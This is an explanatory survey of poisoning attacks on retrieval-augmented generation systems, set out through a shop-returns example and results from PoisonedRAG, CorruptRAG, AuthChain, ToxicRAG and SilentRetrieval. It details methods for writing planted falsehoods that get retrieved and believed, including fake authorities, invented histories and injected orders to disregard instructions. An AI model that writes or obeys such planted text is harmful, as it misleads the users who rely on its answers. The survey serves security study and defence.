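# Retrieval poisoning, context window stuffing and relevance manipulation: attacks on AI systems that read documents and databases

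## How a connected AI system chooses what the model reads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from an outside source and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Researchers at Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta, introduced the method in 2020. A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, and it sometimes gives plausible but false answers. Fetched text helps with both problems, and it lets an organisation use private or recent documents without retraining the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of planting false passages in such systems, lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that use RAG.

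Because the system's answer depends on text that other people wrote, an outsider who can write to the source can change the answer without touching the model. Three attacks exploit this. Retrieval poisoning adds or alters texts so that the system fetches them and answers as the attacker wants. Relevance manipulation shapes a text, true or false, so that the system ranks or prefers it above better ones. Context window stuffing fills so much of the limited space the model reads from that legitimate evidence is left out or obscured.

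### From document to answer

A system's corpus is the collection of texts it can fetch from, such as a company's help pages, Wikipedia or a large part of the web. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, usually a few hundred tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review of the field, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain that large chunks disperse the model's attention, while small ones can break up the meaning. For example, "this period is 30 days" is of little use if the sentence naming the product is in a different chunk.

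An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), an experiment with tampered passages, uses a model that produces 384 numbers per text. The system stores these lists in an index for use when a question arrives.

When a question arrives, the system embeds it too, sometimes with the same model and sometimes with a partner model. The retriever, which is the component that searches the index, compares the question's embedding *q* with the embedding *c* of each chunk. One common comparison is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

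$$q \cdot c = \sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j c_j$$

Another is cosine similarity. It divides the dot product by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction counts:

$$\cos(q,c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}, \qquad \lVert c \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j^2}$$

Ranking chunks by dot product instead of cosine similarity can change their order. For a question embedded at (0.6, 0.8), a chunk at (2, 0) ranks above one at (0.8, 0.6) by dot product (1.2 versus 0.96) but below it by cosine similarity (0.6 versus 0.96). The two measures agree if a system scales every embedding to length 1, as *In RAG We Trust?* does.

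The retriever keeps the *k* best-scoring chunks, the top-k. With *s* for whichever measure the system uses and *n* chunks in the corpus:

$$R_k(q) = \operatorname{Top}_k \{\, s(q,c_1),\, s(q,c_2),\, \dots,\, s(q,c_n) \,\}$$

Ignoring ties, the system selects a chunk if fewer than *k* other chunks score higher. These formulas don't include truth, date or authorship, so a false chunk on the right subject can score as well as a true one. It only has to beat the *k*-th best score in the corpus. A large corpus therefore gives little protection, because adding a few million texts helps only if some of them match that particular question better.

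Embeddings are also limited because the system computes a chunk's numbers long before it receives the question. Many systems therefore fetch more candidates than they need and pass them to a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that processes the question and one candidate together and rescores the pair. Running the reranker on millions of chunks for every question would take far too much computation, but running it on a few dozen candidates is practical. When a system uses a reranker, a planted text has to score well with two models that work differently.

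The remaining passages must fit into the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can read at once, or into the share of it that the developer has set aside for fetched text. Packing means choosing passages for that space, ordering them and cutting those that run over. The lengths of the packed passages must satisfy ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … ≤ *B*, where *B* is the budget in tokens. A simple packer adds passages in ranked order until the budget runs out.

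The last component is the reader, the language model that writes the answer. It receives the packed passages, the question and standing instructions from the developer. *In RAG We Trust?* uses a small Llama model as the reader and instructs it to answer only from the supplied passages, or else reply that it lacks enough information. This instruction is sensible for a model that might make things up, but it may also make the model less likely to use what it learned in training to contradict a bad passage.

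### One question, six passages and a planted seventh

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how many days they have to return a laptop. The correct answer is 30. An attacker, perhaps someone who wants a refund on a two-month-old laptop, wants the assistant to say 90.

The corpus holds six legitimate passages about returns, all consistent with the 30-day rule. The retriever scores them 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66. Suppose *k* is 5, every passage has 400 tokens, the budget is 2,000 tokens, and there is no reranker for now. The top five passages fill the budget exactly, and the one scoring 0.66 is left out. A new passage would have to score above 0.70 to be included.

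Now the attacker gets one passage into the corpus. It is also 400 tokens long, gives the limit as 90 days, and is worded closely enough to the question to score 0.88.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | legitimate, 0.84 | **planted, 0.88** |
| 2 | legitimate, 0.80 | legitimate, 0.84 |
| 3 | legitimate, 0.77 | legitimate, 0.80 |
| 4 | legitimate, 0.74 | legitimate, 0.77 |
| 5 | legitimate, 0.70 | legitimate, 0.74 |
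| Left out | 0.66 | 0.70 and 0.66 |

This one text carries out all three attacks. It puts a falsehood into the corpus, which is retrieval poisoning. Its wording makes the retriever rank it above all six better passages, which is relevance manipulation. At the packing stage, it takes up a fifth of the budget and displaces a legitimate passage, which is context window stuffing. The stuffing is mild because four passages consistent with 30 days remain, and the reader has to choose between them and the false one.

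The attacks also occur separately. An attacker who can edit the passage that already scores 0.84 and change its 30 to 90 has poisoned the source without manipulating its ranking or displacing other passages. A seller who gets an accurate page about extended warranties to rank above the returns policy has manipulated relevance without adding false information. Five accurate but useless texts about returning telephones, all scoring above 0.84, would stuff the context window by taking every slot, leaving the assistant with no evidence about laptops.

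An experiment must be designed carefully to separate these effects. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a study of attacks that make answers useless without making the system refuse, normally retrieves five passages but retrieves six when a planted document is present. The planted document then displaces no legitimate passage, so any damage must come from its content. The paper calls this damage "context contamination" and distinguishes it from "information starvation", where relevant documents are missing. In the laptop example, the same precaution would mean allowing six passages and 2,400 tokens, so the model would still receive the passage that scored 0.70.

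### False facts, orders and training data

Training data poisoning is an older attack with a similar name. The attacker secretly adds examples to the data a model learns from, and the damage stays in the model's parameters until someone retrains it. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard to do when a system uses a model or retriever released by a company such as Meta or Google. Retrieval poisoning adds text to the documents a system searches and leaves the parameters unchanged. It can take effect as soon as the system indexes the added text, and it ends when someone finds and deletes that text.

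Indirect prompt injection is more similar to retrieval poisoning, because it also relies on planted text that the system fetches. But injected text contains commands, such as to disregard the developer's instructions or send data somewhere, while a poisoned passage states a false fact and leaves the model to draw the conclusion. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that injected commands work because generative models take in data and instructions through the same channel.

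A filter that looks for commands can detect an injected order, but a planted falsehood, such as a sentence giving customers 90 days to return a laptop, has the same grammar as an honest policy page. An attacker who writes an order also may not have designed it to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues tested both kinds of text on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with a corpus of about 2.7 million Wikipedia texts. Planted falsehoods produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions and planted orders for 62%, and the retriever fetched the orders less reliably. The orders included the target question, which should have helped them rank, so orders without it would presumably have done worse.

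### Names are not settled

Much of the literature makes these distinctions differently. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry *RAG Poisoning* explicitly covers both false information and malicious instructions. A separate entry, *Retrieval Content Crafting*, covers content that an adversary writes so that users' queries will retrieve it, which is close to relevance manipulation. NIST goes further than MITRE by listing the poisoning of a RAG knowledge base as one technique within indirect prompt injection.

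"Context stuffing" is a more confusing term, because engineers ordinarily use it where no attacker is involved. A post on tianpan.co (2026) uses it for a developer's habit of loading too much text into the prompt, and recommends treating the context window as a budget and filtering out irrelevant passages before they reach the model. In both meanings, surplus text crowds the window, but they differ in who put it there and why. A search for the phrase will turn up a good deal of advice on saving tokens.

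The surveys disagree about how to cut up the field. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 works with a taxonomy called SLOT. The letters stand for four labels:

- Surface is the point where the attacker first acts: the stored knowledge before retrieval (S1), retrieval itself (S2), the retrieved context (S3), or private content that the attacker wants to extract (S4).
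- Layer is the matching point for a defence, from L1 to L4.
- Objective is the property under attack: the integrity of answers, their availability, or the confidentiality of the corpus.
- Target records whether the attacker knows the exact questions in advance (T1) or aims at a whole range of unknown future ones (T2).

Of the 64 works that are mainly about attacks, 42 fall under S1, five under S2, one under S3 and 16 under S4. The S2 count is not a reliable measure of how much research there is on ranking, because SLOT classifies works by the attacker's first move. FlippedRAG, for example, manipulates rankings to shift the opinion an answer expresses, but it counts as S1 because it begins with planted text. The imbalance between attack and defence is more reliable. Xu and colleagues found 42 attacks on stored knowledge and four works whose main defence operates at the same point.

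Other surveys classify attacks differently. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) group them by whether they are intended to harm accuracy, privacy or fairness. In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) group them by pipeline stage and give packing its own heading, calling it "critical but underexplored".

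| Survey | Sorts attacks by | Retrieval poisoning | Relevance manipulation | Context window stuffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | where the attacker first acts | S1 | S1 if through planted text, S2 if through the query or the retriever | no class of its own |
| Palanisamy and colleagues | pipeline stage | retrieval and index attacks | mostly retrieval and index attacks | context-construction and packing attacks |
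| Mu and colleagues | component under attack | attacks on building the database | attacks on the retriever | no class of its own |
| Tran and colleagues | harm intended | mostly accuracy attacks | no class of its own | no class of its own |

Three of the four schemes have no category for context window stuffing. This is some evidence that researchers have studied it less, although the lack of a category also tends to make any existing work harder to find.

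### Who can write into a corpus, and what they know

If the corpus is the web, anyone with a website can add text to it. If it is Wikipedia, any editor can, at least until another editor reverts the change. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Employees can write to a company's private store, and so can outsiders if the company indexes what they send. If the shop's assistant draws on product reviews, support tickets or incoming email, any customer can add text to what it searches. MITRE says attackers can get text in either by breaking into the system or by abusing the ordinary process by which it takes in new documents.

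Researchers usually assume that the attacker can add texts but cannot read or delete the others, which Tran and colleagues call insert-only access. *In RAG We Trust?* assumes an intruder later in the pipeline, for example in a compromised cache, who rewrites passages after the retriever has chosen them and before the model reads them. This intruder needs deeper access to the system but does not have to make a text rank high enough to be retrieved.

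An attacker also has to find out which sources a system uses. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* describes doing this by searching the system's public documentation, or by questioning the system and watching for references to its sources. When an assistant cites its pages for transparency, the citations also help attackers identify those sources.

A white-box attacker knows the inner workings of the component under attack and a black-box attacker does not, but papers differ on the details. For Zou and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters, while a black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the ability to query the retriever. In both settings, the attacker cannot see the corpus or query the reader. Tran and colleagues let a black-box attacker send queries and observe the responses, and reserve "gray-box" for intermediate cases, such as access to an embedding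 service or to the reader's token probabilities. Two black-box success rates can therefore rest on different assumptions, especially about whether the attacker could test the attack beforehand.

White-box access is a realistic assumption for some systems because they use publicly available components. ChatRTX, a RAG product from the chip maker NVIDIA, by default uses a retriever that anyone can download. An attacker with the same retriever as the laptop assistant could compute that a draft scores 0.88 before submitting it. To work out that the score to beat is 0.70, the attacker would also need the other passages. An insert-only attacker cannot read these from the document store, but a shop's returns pages are usually on its website.

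The attacker also may not know how the question will be worded. The laptop example is a T1 case because it fixes one question. Real customers will ask about refunds, "sending it back" or a change of mind, and each version has its own embedding and ranking. Xu and colleagues class 31 of the 64 attack works as T2, but only two of the 56 defence works and one of the 15 evaluation works, so defences have mostly been tested against attackers who knew the question.

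### How experiments keep score

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer. With *M* questions *Q*ᵢ and chosen answers *R*ᵢ:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\,[\text{the system's answer to } Q_i \text{ matches } R_i]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise, so 97 matches on 100 questions give an ASR of 97%. Zou and colleagues count a match when the attacker's chosen answer appears anywhere in the system's answer, because requiring an identical string would reject a full sentence that contains the chosen answer. This means that if the chosen answer is "90", a reply that the limit is 30 days and not 90 counts as a success for the attacker. To check the rule, they also judged answers by hand for five readers under two versions of their attack. The automatic count was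 higher than the manual count in eight of the ten comparisons, by at most eight percentage points. The method is therefore serviceable, but small differences between attacks may mean nothing.

ASR describes the end of the pipeline. To see whether planted texts got as far as the top-k, researchers borrow three measures from search. Suppose the attacker plants *N* texts for a question and *r* of them appear among the *k* that the retriever returns:

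$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{r}{N}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2r}{k+N}$$

Precision is the share of retrieved texts that the attacker planted, and recall is the share of the attacker's texts that were retrieved. Unlike in an ordinary search engine, high values are bad here because the texts found are the attacker's. In the laptop example, *N* and *r* are both 1 and *k* is 5, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. F1 is low even though the attacker could not have done better with one text, because it can reach 1 only when *N* equals *k*. F1 scores from studies that plant different numbers of texts are therefore not comparable.

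Zou and colleagues plant five texts and retrieve five, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. Their black-box F1 of 0.96 on Natural Questions means that planted texts filled an average of 4.8 of the five slots, leaving the reader almost no legitimate evidence to weigh against the false answer. The 97% success rate in that experiment therefore reflects both poisoning and displacement, and it does not show how a reader would treat one false passage among four true ones.

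Getting planted text retrieved achieves little on its own. When the researchers planted copies of the target question with no answer attached, the retriever fetched every copy (an F1 of 1.0), but the attack success rate was 3%.

Studies also differ in which questions they count. Without any attack, the default system of Zou and colleagues answered 70% of the chosen Natural Questions items correctly. The study kept the other 30% in its total, which therefore mixes cases where an attack overturned a good answer with cases where there was none to overturn. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* discards the questions that its system handles badly without an attack, between 5% and 33% depending on the data set, retriever and reader. This isolates the harm an attack does, but the resulting rate applies only to questions the system could already answer well.

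## Planting false passages for a chosen question

Most research on retrieval poisoning builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. *TRIS* (2026), a paper about a defence, credits it as the first systematic demonstration of poisoning at the retrieval stage against systems built on large language models. In a close forerunner from 2023, Zhong and colleagues planted strings of random characters that a retriever fetched for all sorts of questions, but the strings contained no false answer for the language model to repeat. Each text planted in PoisonedRAG targets one question and contains an answer chosen by the attacker.

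### The attacker's problem

The attacker picks *M* questions *Q*ᵢ, picks a false answer *R*ᵢ for each, and can add *N* texts per question to the corpus 𝒟. Call the whole set of added texts Γ. Zou and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\,[\,\text{LLM}(Q_i;\, \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\, \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\,]$$

Here ℰ(*Q*ᵢ; 𝒟 ∪ Γ) denotes the top-k passages that the retriever returns for *Q*ᵢ once the planted texts are in the corpus, and LLM(…) denotes the answer that the reader model generates from them. The attacker aims to maximise the ASR and can do so only by choosing Γ.

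An attacker who can see neither the corpus nor the reader can't solve the problem directly. Even with full access it would be hard, because the search would cover every possible sequence of words and each trial would need a pass through a very large model. So the paper replaces the problem with two conditions that the attacker can work on separately.

- The retrieval condition: the planted text *P* must be among the top-k passages for the question *Q*.
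- The generation condition: a language model that reads *P* alone as its context must answer *Q* with *R*.

The retrieval condition is exact, since a text that the retriever leaves out cannot affect the answer. The generation condition is an approximation, because in a working system *P* will usually appear alongside other passages, and the attacker doesn't know which. Zou and colleagues assume that a text that is convincing by itself is also more likely to determine the answer when other passages are present.

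The paper calls both conditions necessary, which is slightly too strong for the second, the generation condition. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a false claim across two passages that lead to the wrong answer only when a model reads them together. The generation condition isn't sufficient either, because a text that passes the test alone can still fail to produce the wrong answer when the model reads it alongside four genuine passages.

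### Why each text has two parts

The two conditions can pull against each other. A text that merely repeats the question will score very well with the retriever but gives the reader nothing to say. A text written to persuade may drift away from the question's wording and miss the top-k. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

The symbol ⊕ means placing one text after the other. *I* carries the false answer and *S* gets the whole text fetched.

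In the laptop example, suppose a false text about a 90-day limit scores 0.68 by itself. It misses the top five because the fifth-place passage, which is legitimate, scores 0.70. Putting the customer's question in front of the false text raises its score to 0.86, which moves it to first place and pushes the legitimate passage out of the top five.

The attacker makes *I* first. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, then checked whether a model reading only that passage gave the false answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 wrote another, up to 50 attempts. The average number of attempts was between 1.2 and 2.7, depending on the data set. Four weaker models, including the small Llama-2-7B, could also write the passages when given two worked examples. Their passages produced ASRs between 79% and 99% in the black-box version of the attack.

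*S* depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box version, *S* is the question itself, on the reasoning that no other text would resemble the question more closely. This requires no access to the retriever and almost no computing time.

In the white-box version the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can search for something better:

$$S = \underset{S'}{\arg\max} \; \text{sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(S' \oplus I)\big)$$

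*f*_Q is the model that embeds questions, and *f*_T is the model that embeds passages. The search starts from the question and swaps words one at a time, using the retriever's gradients to estimate which swaps will raise the similarity. The search took about 26 seconds per text. The result is usually a string of half-sensible words followed by a fluent false paragraph. A variant that substitutes only synonyms keeps the text readable but took 64 to 77 seconds.

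### What five planted texts achieved

Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three data sets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA come with corpora taken from Wikipedia, and many HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one article. The MS-MARCO corpus consists of web documents collected through Bing. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question and checked by hand that it was wrong. The default system used the public retriever Contriever and passed five texts (*k* = 5) to its reader, Google's PaLM 2. The attacker planted five texts per question.

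| Data set | Texts in the corpus | Correct answers without attack | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

The black-box attack also worked on readers other than PaLM 2, with an ASR of 88% to 99% across eight readers and all three data sets. It worked on a larger corpus too. When the researchers cut a complete English Wikipedia into 21 million texts of 100 words and planted the same number of texts per question as before, the attack succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions.

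Oddly, the white-box attack, which uses the retriever's parameters, did no better than the black-box one on any of the three data sets with PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues suspect that the white-box attack's word-swapping slightly damages the meaning of the text, and that a plainly stated question at the front also helps the model connect the false claim with what the user asked. If so, *S* also helps meet the generation condition, and the roles of the two parts are less separate than the formula suggests.

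The planted texts rarely affected other questions. Across 1,000 other questions from Natural Questions, black-box texts were among the retrieved passages for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. White-box texts were retrieved for 0.9% and changed 0.4% of the answers. This precision helps an attacker, because an operator who samples the system's answers at random will almost never see a bad one.

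An attacker needs to guess what people will ask but not their exact wording, at least when the rewording keeps the meaning. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase each question five ways without changing the planted texts. The black-box attack success rate fell to 87% on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS-MARCO.

### Do both conditions matter?

The researchers also planted each part of the black-box text alone, again with five copies or versions per question. F1 here equals the share of the five slots filled by planted texts.

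| Data set | Question alone: F1 | Question alone: ASR | False text alone: F1 | False text alone: ASR | Both: F1 | Both: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.0 | 3% | 0.48 | 69% | 0.96 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 1.0 | 6% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.0 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 1.0 | 2% | 0.36 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

The bare question rarely succeeds on any of the three data sets, so the generation condition is necessary. The evidence on the retrieval part is more mixed. Adding the question raises the false text's success rate from 69% to 97% on Natural Questions and from 57% to 91% on MS-MARCO, but it adds nothing on HotpotQA, where the false text alone already fills 99% of the slots. A passage written to answer a question will mention the same people and things as the question, and sometimes that is enough for a retriever to select it.

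GCG, a method designed to break models' safety rules, searches for a string of symbols that pushes a model towards a particular output. Zou and colleagues adapted it to find strings that would elicit the false answer when used as context. The retriever never fetched these strings on any of the three data sets, and the attack success rate was 1% or 2%.

### Five texts in five slots

In the main experiment, planted texts left the reader almost nothing else to read. To see what happens when some legitimate passages remain, the researchers fixed the number of planted texts among the five that the reader received:

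| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

These are black-box rates. The numbers make it possible to write the ASR as a sum over cases:

$$\text{ASR} = \sum_{j=0}^{k} p_j \, a_j$$

where *p*ⱼ is the share of questions for which exactly *j* planted texts reach the reader, and *a*ⱼ is the success rate among those questions. The retrieval condition is about *p* and the generation condition about *a*. In the main experiment nearly all of the weight lies on *j* = 5 or close to it, where *a* is close to 1.

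The 97% figure therefore mostly measures retrieval. It also reflects the reader's instructions, which were to answer from the supplied passages or else say it didn't know. Given five false passages and no true one, a reader that followed those instructions perfectly would give the false answer. The top row of the table, where the attack works about half the time, is better evidence of whether readers accept false passages.

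Even that row may overstate the attack's strength, because the other four passages need not contain the right answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model judge how many of the top five texts were relevant to each of 50 Natural Questions items when there was no attack. For most questions, fewer than three were. A single planted text in these benchmarks therefore often competes with one or two passages that contradict it, and sometimes with none. The laptop assistant is better protected, since all four remaining passages are consistent with 30 days.

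The same pattern appears when *N* and *k* vary. With *k* held at 5, the ASR rises as the attacker plants up to five texts, then levels off because the reader receives only five passages. If *N* is held at 5 instead, the ASR stays high until *k* passes 5, then declines as legitimate passages come in. At *k* = 50, where planted texts make up about a tenth of what the reader receives, the black-box attack still produced the chosen answer for 41% of HotpotQA questions. An attacker could raise the rate again by planting more texts.

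Some attacks failed because the false passages were poorly drafted, not because of competition. GPT-4 occasionally put the true answer into the false passage. One passage said that an ion "typically known as" acetate now had another name, and the model reading it answered acetate. Other passages set the false claim in an alternate universe, and the model answered that the claim was not true in reality. A more careful writer could avoid these mistakes.

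### Cutting the budget to one text

Planting five near-identical passages takes more work than planting one, and it gives an editor or a filter five chances to notice. Later researchers have therefore asked how much an attacker can do with a single text per question. For one text, the sum above shrinks to roughly *p*₁ × *a*₁, provided that the reader seldom gives the false answer unprompted. Because a single text can't fill the retrieval slots, it has to be retrieved and then outweigh the other passages retrieved with it.

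#### CorruptRAG: discrediting the other passages

CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, starts the planted text with the question, as PoisonedRAG does, but changes how the false claim is presented. The attacker states the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest information. In the laptop example, the attacker would acknowledge that many pages give a 30-day limit but describe them as old. The four legitimate passages would then count less clearly against the planted text, because it has led the reader to expect them to agree. The attacker has to know the correct answer to write such a text, but this is easy when the returns policy is published.

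CorruptRAG has two versions. CorruptRAG-AS fills in a fixed template. CorruptRAG-AK has a language model rewrite the filled-in template as a coherent statement, which is meant to also affect answers to related questions, such as whether a customer can return a laptop after two months.

| Reader (Natural Questions) | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG-AS | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54% | 90% | 94% |
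| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58% | 94% | 93% |

The retriever fetched the single PoisonedRAG text for 99% of the questions and the CorruptRAG texts for 98%. Since *p*₁ is practically the same, the difference in ASR comes from *a*₁, the chance that the reader adopts the claim once it has the text. This is unusually clean evidence that better wording can make up for planting fewer texts. The order of the pieces within a text also matters. With GPT-4o-mini, stating the false answer before dismissing the true one lowered the AS version's ASR from 97% to 88%, and moving the question to the end lowered it to 78%. The ASR stayed about the same as *k*, the number of texts passed to the reader, rose from 5 to 30.

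The same experiment found that planted instructions beat planted falsehoods when only one text is planted per question. Zou and colleagues had found the reverse with five texts. With GPT-4o-mini, an instruction to give the false answer succeeded on 85% of the Natural Questions items, against 69% for the PoisonedRAG text, and instructions also did better with the other three reader models. A single instruction can override the four unpoisoned passages that a single falsehood would have to compete with.

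CorruptRAG's text is phrased as a statement of fact and behaves like one, though it tells the reader how to regard the other sources, as an order might. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it works as an order by adding a line to the reader's instructions that warned it to ignore any orders further down. On Natural Questions, with GPT-4-turbo as the reader, the warning reduced the success rate of real orders from 78% to 63% but left CorruptRAG-AS at 94%.

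#### AuthChain: matching the question and borrowing authority

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot Dominance*, name three obstacles to an attack that plants a single text. Language models tend to favour an answer that several passages share, and they also favour one that agrees with what they learned in training. The third obstacle is that a question pasted at the start of a passage looks unnatural, which can make the passage less credible.

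The AuthChain attack does not paste the question into the planted passage. A language model first identifies the question's purpose, the things it mentions and the relations between them. It then writes a passage that covers all of these, and a second model checks for gaps and returns the passage for revision if needed. This took 1.3 rounds on average. The method suits questions with several linked parts, because the planted passage covers every part, while each honest passage may cover only one. Finally, the attacker adds a second block of text that attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives it a recent date. In the laptop example, this block might claim that a consumer body confirmed the 90-day limit last month.

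One AuthChain text produced the chosen answer for 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions items, averaged over six reader models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. One PoisonedRAG text averaged about 60%, 45% and 56% on the same datasets. Leaving out the pasted question reduced retrieval only slightly, with AuthChain's text reaching the top five results for 94% of Natural Questions items, compared with 97% for PoisonedRAG's.

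When tested alone, the appeal to authority reached the top five for only 65% of Natural Questions items. The evidence chain alone reached it for 93%, but persuaded the reader less often than the two blocks together. So the chain mainly secures *p*₁ and the appeal to authority raises *a*₁. This is roughly the same division as *S* and *I*, although both blocks now read as ordinary prose.

*One Shot Dominance* tests how citing an authority changes the effect of a false passage, using 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any retrieved text. The researchers took authentic passages, changed the correct answer to a wrong one, and compared these forgeries with versions that also cited an institution and a date.

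| Share of passages that were correct | Plain forgery: average ASR | With authority: average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 32% | 61% |
| Three quarters | 9% | 45% |

The averages cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, the newest of the three. When three quarters of the passages were correct, it accepted the bare false statement for 2.5% of the questions and the version with invented credentials for 46%.

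Rephrasing the questions also changed AuthChain's ASR by only a few points in either direction. Three rounds of related dialogue before the question weakened the attack more, lowering the ASR with GPT-3.5 from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that the dialogue may have supplied evidence for the right answer. Most experiments in this field test a single question on a system with no conversation history, so they don't measure this effect.

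#### ToxicRAG: telling a story about the change

CorruptRAG's passages say that the old answer is out of date but don't explain why. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, add an explanation. Their text says that the correct answer used to be true, invents events that changed it, and claims that several authorities now agree on the new one. A shop's returns page in this style would mention the 30-day rule, describe a review that led the company to abandon it, and cite trade associations that have recorded the change. By default, the text is about 220 words long and cites up to 15 invented authorities. A language model writes it and, as in PoisonedRAG, tests it with no other passages present, revising it at most twice. Even without revision, the invented story accounted for much of the attack's success.

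Using one text, ToxicRAG had an attack success rate of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO, across four reader models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues also limited the rival attacks to one text, and ToxicRAG came first in eleven of the twelve combinations of reader and data set and tied in the other.

These figures are weak evidence about retrieval. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 legitimate passages instead of the full 2.7 million. The same index held a planted text for each of the 100 questions, so nearly half of its passages were false, and planted texts took a similar share of the slots, 47%. The paper also acknowledges that each figure comes from a single run and that the compared attacks may not have faced the same questions.

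MS-MARCO, with 9,139 legitimate passages, was the hardest of the three tests. At least one planted text reached the top five for 66% of the questions under ToxicRAG and 83% under CorruptRAG-AK, yet the two had almost the same ASR. The ToxicRAG text seems to be retrieved less often but to succeed more often when it is. It may be retrieved less often because a long story about events and institutions can stray further from the question than a short text that begins by repeating it.

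#### SilentRetrieval: surviving its own false claim

Adding a false claim to a passage that ranks well can lower its ranking, a problem Qian (2026) addresses in *SilentRetrieval*. An attacker might copy the returns page that scores 0.84 and append a sentence about 90 days. But the embedding represents the whole passage, and the new sentence can shift it enough that the score falls below 0.70. When Qian used a language model to append the false claim to the top-ranked passage for each question, the altered passage reached the top ten for only 38% of the questions.

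Before the false answer is added, SilentRetrieval uses the retriever's gradients to replace words in the passage, several positions at a time, so that it will still match the question afterward. It rejects any candidate whose perplexity is too high. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and clumsy or garbled writing scores high. A language model then continues the passage in the same style with a sentence containing the false answer. On a Natural Questions corpus of 361,000 passages, 84.6% of the finished texts reached the top ten results, and their perplexity was close to that of genuine passages (32.4 against 28.4).

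SilentRetrieval had an attack success rate of 57.5% on Natural Questions and 54.8% on the full MS-MARCO set of 8.8 million passages. It is a white-box attack and took about 15 minutes to prepare each text. Texts prepared for one retriever were less effective against five others. They reached the top ten results for 65% of the questions on average and succeeded for 39%.

In one of the paper's controls, the prepared passage was in the corpus but contained no false claim, and the judge still credited the attacker's answer for 21.3% of the questions. The reader sometimes gave that answer without having read it in the planted text, or the judge sometimes credited it when the reader hadn't given it. In either case, the planted claim doesn't account for all of the 57.5%.

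### Comparing the one-text attacks

All four papers also use PoisonedRAG with one text as a baseline, which gives a common reference point, although the test conditions differ a good deal. The figures are for Natural Questions, and ranges show the variation across readers.

| Attack | What the single text has to do | Legitimate texts in the corpus | ASR | PoisonedRAG with one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
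| CorruptRAG | discredit the passages beside it | 2.7 million | 85–97% | 52–69% |
| AuthChain | cover the whole question and override what the model already knows | 2.7 million | 74–81% | 44–67% |
| ToxicRAG | explain why the old answer no longer holds | 115–127 | 86–91% | 30–46% |
| SilentRetrieval | stay retrievable and fluent with the claim added | 361,000 | 57.5% | 48.2% |

The last column shows the firmest result in this literature. Five research groups, including Zou and colleagues, who reported 48% for one planted text among five, found that a single PoisonedRAG text succeeds for roughly a third to two thirds of the questions, which is a serious rate but far below 97%.

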